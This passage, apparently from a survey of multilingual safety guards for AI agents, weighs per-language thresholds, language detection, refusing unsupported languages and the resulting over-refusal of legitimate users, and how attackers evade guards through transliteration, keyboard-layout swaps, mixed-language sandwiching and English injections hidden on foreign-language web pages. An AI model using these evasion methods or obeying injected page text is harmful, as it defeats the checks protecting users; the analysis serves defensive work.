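Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention separate thresholds for different languages as another untested remedy for agent guards, but their results suggest that a threshold for a whole language may be too coarse. When they translated requests into Swahili, the overall false-positive rate of Nemotron 3.5 30B fell by only 0.8 points, but the share of steps it blocked for one request about a to-do list fell from 95% to 37%. The small overall change seems to give little reason for a Swahili threshold, and a new one would shift the verdicts on every other request as well as this one.

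### Routing and refusing by language

Separate thresholds, translation and specialized guards all require software to identify the language first. Upadhayay and Behzadan don't report how accurate their language detector is, and none of the other guard studies measures language identification on short, mixed or romanized messages. A two-word greeting may be valid in several languages, and a sentence in romanized Hindi with English nouns has no single correct label. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* acknowledges that identification is also weaker for low-resource languages.

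X-Guard has a rule for one kind of mixed message, a harmful question placed between harmless ones in other languages. Its detector checks for this pattern, and its translator then translates each part separately. On 100 prompts in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them unsafe, X-Guard was 83% accurate, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The prompts all use one template, so the result may not extend to messages that switch languages within a sentence.

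Attackers can also disguise the language. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* lists transliteration and keyboard-layout substitutions among the techniques used in Russian attacks, and notes that published tests provide little information about how guards handle such combinations. A language detector that mistakes the disguised text for English would send it to an English guard without translation.

The simplest policy is to refuse messages in languages that the guard doesn't support. This stops attacks in those languages as long as the language detector recognizes the language, but it also blocks every legitimate message in them. If 1% of an application's harmless messages are in Swahili, refusing them adds at most one percentage point to the overall false-positive rate, so an operator who looks only at that figure could easily miss that the rate for people who write in Swahili is 100%.

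The language detector's mistakes also cause refusals for people writing in supported languages. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 messages are in an unsupported language. A detector that recognizes 90 of these and mislabels 1% of the other 9,900 will cause 189 refusals, 99 of them for people writing in supported languages. Short messages and mixed languages would probably produce many of these errors, so bilingual users would be affected most.

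Accepting messages in languages the guard does not support also puts the people who write them at a disadvantage. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that someone who asks a question in their own language can get less protection than someone who asks in English. An operator could instead send these messages to a large general-purpose model. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5 caught nearly every attack but took about 14 seconds per prompt. If one message in 100 were sent to it, the average delay would rise by only 0.14 seconds, but people writing in an unsupported language such as Swahili would wait about 14 seconds each time.

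Web pages need a different rule from messages. Many of the injections Perplexity's agent found on non-English pages were at least partly in English. A router that gives each page one language label would treat an English injection in a Russian forum as Russian text, and a policy of refusing Russian would block the whole forum because of one comment. Identifying the language of each passage would avoid this, but the detector would have shorter texts to judge.
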